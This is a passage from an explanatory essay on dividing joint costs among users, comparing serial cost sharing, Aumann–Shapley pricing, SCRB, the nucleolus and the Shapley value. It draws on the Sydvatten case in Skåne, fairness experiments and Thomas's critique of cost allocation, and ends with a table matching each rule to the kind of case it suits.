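Under the serial rule, the farms pay 3, 11 and 22. If the largest farm doubles its use, the two smaller farms still pay 3 and 11. Under Aumann–Shapley pricing, the same change raises the price to 9, and the smallest farm pays 9 instead of 6.

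This protection has a drawback when larger supplies are cheaper per unit. If the first three units cost 6 each and later ones cost 2, the six units cost 24. The Aumann–Shapley price is 4 per unit, so the farms pay 4, 8 and 12. Under the serial rule they pay 6, 8 and 10. The smallest farm then pays as much as it would alone, so it gains nothing from sharing.

*Cost Allocation with Variable Production and the Shapley Value* (2019) sorts the axioms behind such rules into the same two groups as for fixed demands. One group relies on additivity, and the other requires a user's charge to fall when its marginal costs fall.

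### What organizations have adopted

In Skåne, the municipalities that formed the Sydvatten company to plan the region's water supply chose to divide costs by population. Young and colleagues were not surprised, because the costs concerned long-term investments, nobody could forecast demand reliably, and a head count is hard to dispute. They concluded that such a rule may even be better than SCRB if the measure seems fair and people accept the figures.

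The comparison with stand-alone costs doesn't show how much Sydvatten overcharged anyone, since the study's cost table left out the company's main project, the long tunnel to Lake Bolmen. But the head-count rule was under pressure by the time of the study. The tunnel's costs had escalated, demand was growing more slowly than expected, and estimates of local water supplies had improved. The project needed more municipalities to join to be viable, and those with good local sources had less reason to pay by head count.

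The Tennessee Valley Authority said it relied on judgment, although its charges were close to the results of a formula. Water agencies in the United States and Japan later openly adopted the separable costs-remaining benefits (SCRB) method. Firms have used simpler rules. Biddle and Steinberg describe a 1968 survey by Mautz and Skousen in which 306 of 346 firms divided common costs among their divisions, in some cases by sales or assets. More than 73 percent of the firms used more than one method.

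People have paid Shapley charges in small cases, such as ranchers sharing the upkeep of a ditch or the two hosts who split Shapley's travel bill. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), working at Cornell University, applied the approach to a larger organization. They considered an institution that buys telephone service in bulk and must recover the cost from many small users. They derived rates from the Aumann-Shapley value and computed them for an actual case.

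Recent studies of electricity have mostly calculated charges without billing anyone. Park, Kwag and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Cost Allocation in Energy Communities*, model neighborhoods that share solar panels, batteries and flexible demand. One community's actions can change electricity prices elsewhere on the local network, so they use the Shapley value to divide the resulting savings. They tested the method in simulations on standard model networks. Eriksen and Kazempour's Danish study used a real supplier's data but calculated the charges after the year had ended. Such studies can show whether a rule can be computed and whether any group would gain by leaving, but not whether customers would accept the bill.

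### What impartial people consider fair

In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, De Clippel and Rozen (2020) tested people's views directly. In each session, they designated three participants as recipients, who earned baskets of fictitious objects by answering a quiz. The other participants saw what each combination of baskets was worth and decided how to divide the value of all three among the recipients. They did this for seven sets of values. Their choices did not affect their own pay, and one randomly chosen decision determined what the recipients received.

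Nearly everyone divided the money equally when the recipients' positions were identical, but many divided it unequally when the positions differed. On average, the choices were consistent with symmetry and additivity but clearly violated the dummy axiom, because people gave money to recipients who added nothing. A mixture of equal division and the Shapley value, with about 37 percent of the weight on the latter, explained more than 97 percent of the variation in average choices. This mixture also described 93 percent of participants better than the nucleolus or another rule based on equality.

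The results hardly changed when the experimenters assigned the baskets at random instead of through a quiz. In a third version, participants divided a fee among three imaginary musicians, and the weight on the Shapley value was about 50 percent larger, at roughly 55 percent.

This sense of fairness can lead to divisions far from the core, as the paper's example of three musicians shows. The trio earns $900. Musicians 1 and 2 would earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 would earn $600, and 2 and 3 would earn $400, while nobody can play alone. The Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200, and a 55 percent mixture gives about $355, $300 and $245. The only division in the core is $500, $300 and $100. Under the mixture, the first two musicians would together receive $655, although they could earn $800 without the third.

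D'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, questioned whether the mixture holds more widely. In the earlier experiment, no recipient's basket was worth anything by itself. D'Eon and Larson asked people recruited online to divide 60 pieces of gold among three video game players who could also earn something alone. After they removed careless answers, 75 participants remained in one experiment and 74 in another.

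People gave much more weight to what each player could earn alone than the Shapley value does. In one game, the players could earn 15, 15 and 0 alone, and their Shapley shares were 30, 15 and 15. The third player added enough to the pairs to make up for earning nothing alone. In games of this type, however, most answers lay between an equal split and 30, 30 and 0. In four of these games, nobody chose the Shapley value. The answers violated both additivity and the dummy axiom.

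The second study is probably closer to the waterworks example, where the towns' stand-alone costs differ greatly. It suggests that residents might prefer each town to pay the same fraction of its stand-alone cost, even though that ignores B's position in the middle. However, participants in both experiments divided gains, and people may think differently about a bill.

A planner using the mixture should apply it to the savings, because applying it to the whole cost would charge C more than its own plant would cost. With the 37 percent weight applied to savings, A pays $5.99 million, B $3.62 million and C $0.99 million, and each town pays less than it would alone. A town that contributed nothing to the savings would still receive some of them. The experiments suggest people accept this, but the towns paying for it might not.

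### Whether every division is arbitrary

The accountant Arthur Thomas rejected cost allocation itself in 1974. He argued that many methods fit the same facts, so no observation can show that one of them is right. Young reports the conclusion that cost allocation is an "irrational activity that should be indulged in rarely if at all." Many economists agree when the shares affect production, because the shares can then cause losses like the one that occurs when C refuses its Shapley charge.

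Mautz and Skousen's study of six diversified companies gives Thomas some support. They found that changing the cost-sharing method could change which divisions appeared to perform best.

Others have tried to explain why firms still allocate joint costs. Biddle and Steinberg discuss Jerold Zimmerman's suggestion that a fixed overhead charge works like a tax, leaving managers less to spend on perks. They object that such a tax would work equally well if there were no cost to divide, and that managers could take jobs elsewhere. Zimmerman's other example is more convincing. When a university's staff share a long-distance telephone line, each call can delay other callers. A charge based on the line's fixed cost can substitute for a charge based on that delay, which is hard to measure.

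Parties that have to pay a joint bill must divide it somehow. Thomas's argument shows that the cost table doesn't determine a single division, but it doesn't show that every division is equally defensible. In Skåne, A pays between 19.54 and 20.36 million crowns under the five rules that use stand-alone costs. Under population shares it pays 10.13 million, far less than the 17.36 million it adds to the cost. Thomas's objection is stronger for K, whose share ranges from 3.52 to 6.61 million under the same five rules.

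### Matching the rule to the case

Young considers the Shapley value and the nucleolus the strongest general rules and lets the situation decide between them. Tijs and Driessen add that the choice also depends on the participants' ideas of fairness and on how easily they can understand the calculation. The table gives a starting point:

| Feature of the case | Rule to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
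| Costs are concave and known for every group | Shapley value | Every group pays no more than it would alone, and cost increases never lower the bill of a player they affect |
| Divisions of a firm, with charges recalculated regularly | Shapley value | A manager who cuts the division's incremental costs never pays more |
| Independent parties, a single final bill, costs not concave | Nucleolus | No group has a reason to leave if any division can prevent it |
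| The same, but the parties must agree before the total is known | Per capita nucleolus | It has the same protection, and an overrun raises every bill |
| Four or more purposes, with little money for cost studies | SCRB | It needs few figures, but the planner should check the groups most likely to leave |
| No credible estimates of the alternatives | Population or use | People can verify the measure, though some may pay more than they would alone |
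| Users choose quantities and should face the same price for the same product | Aumann–Shapley prices | The prices cover the cost and reflect each product's marginal costs |
| Users choose quantities and heavy use raises the cost per unit | Serial cost sharing | Small users don't pay for the growth of large ones |

When a case fits more than one row, it helps to calculate the charges under each rule before arguing about principles. For the three towns, the charges under the Shapley value, SCRB and the nucleolus differ by at most 0.14 million dollars for any town. Plausible errors in the engineers' estimates could change B's Shapley charge by 0.20 million, so these towns would gain more from better cost estimates than from a long debate about the rule.
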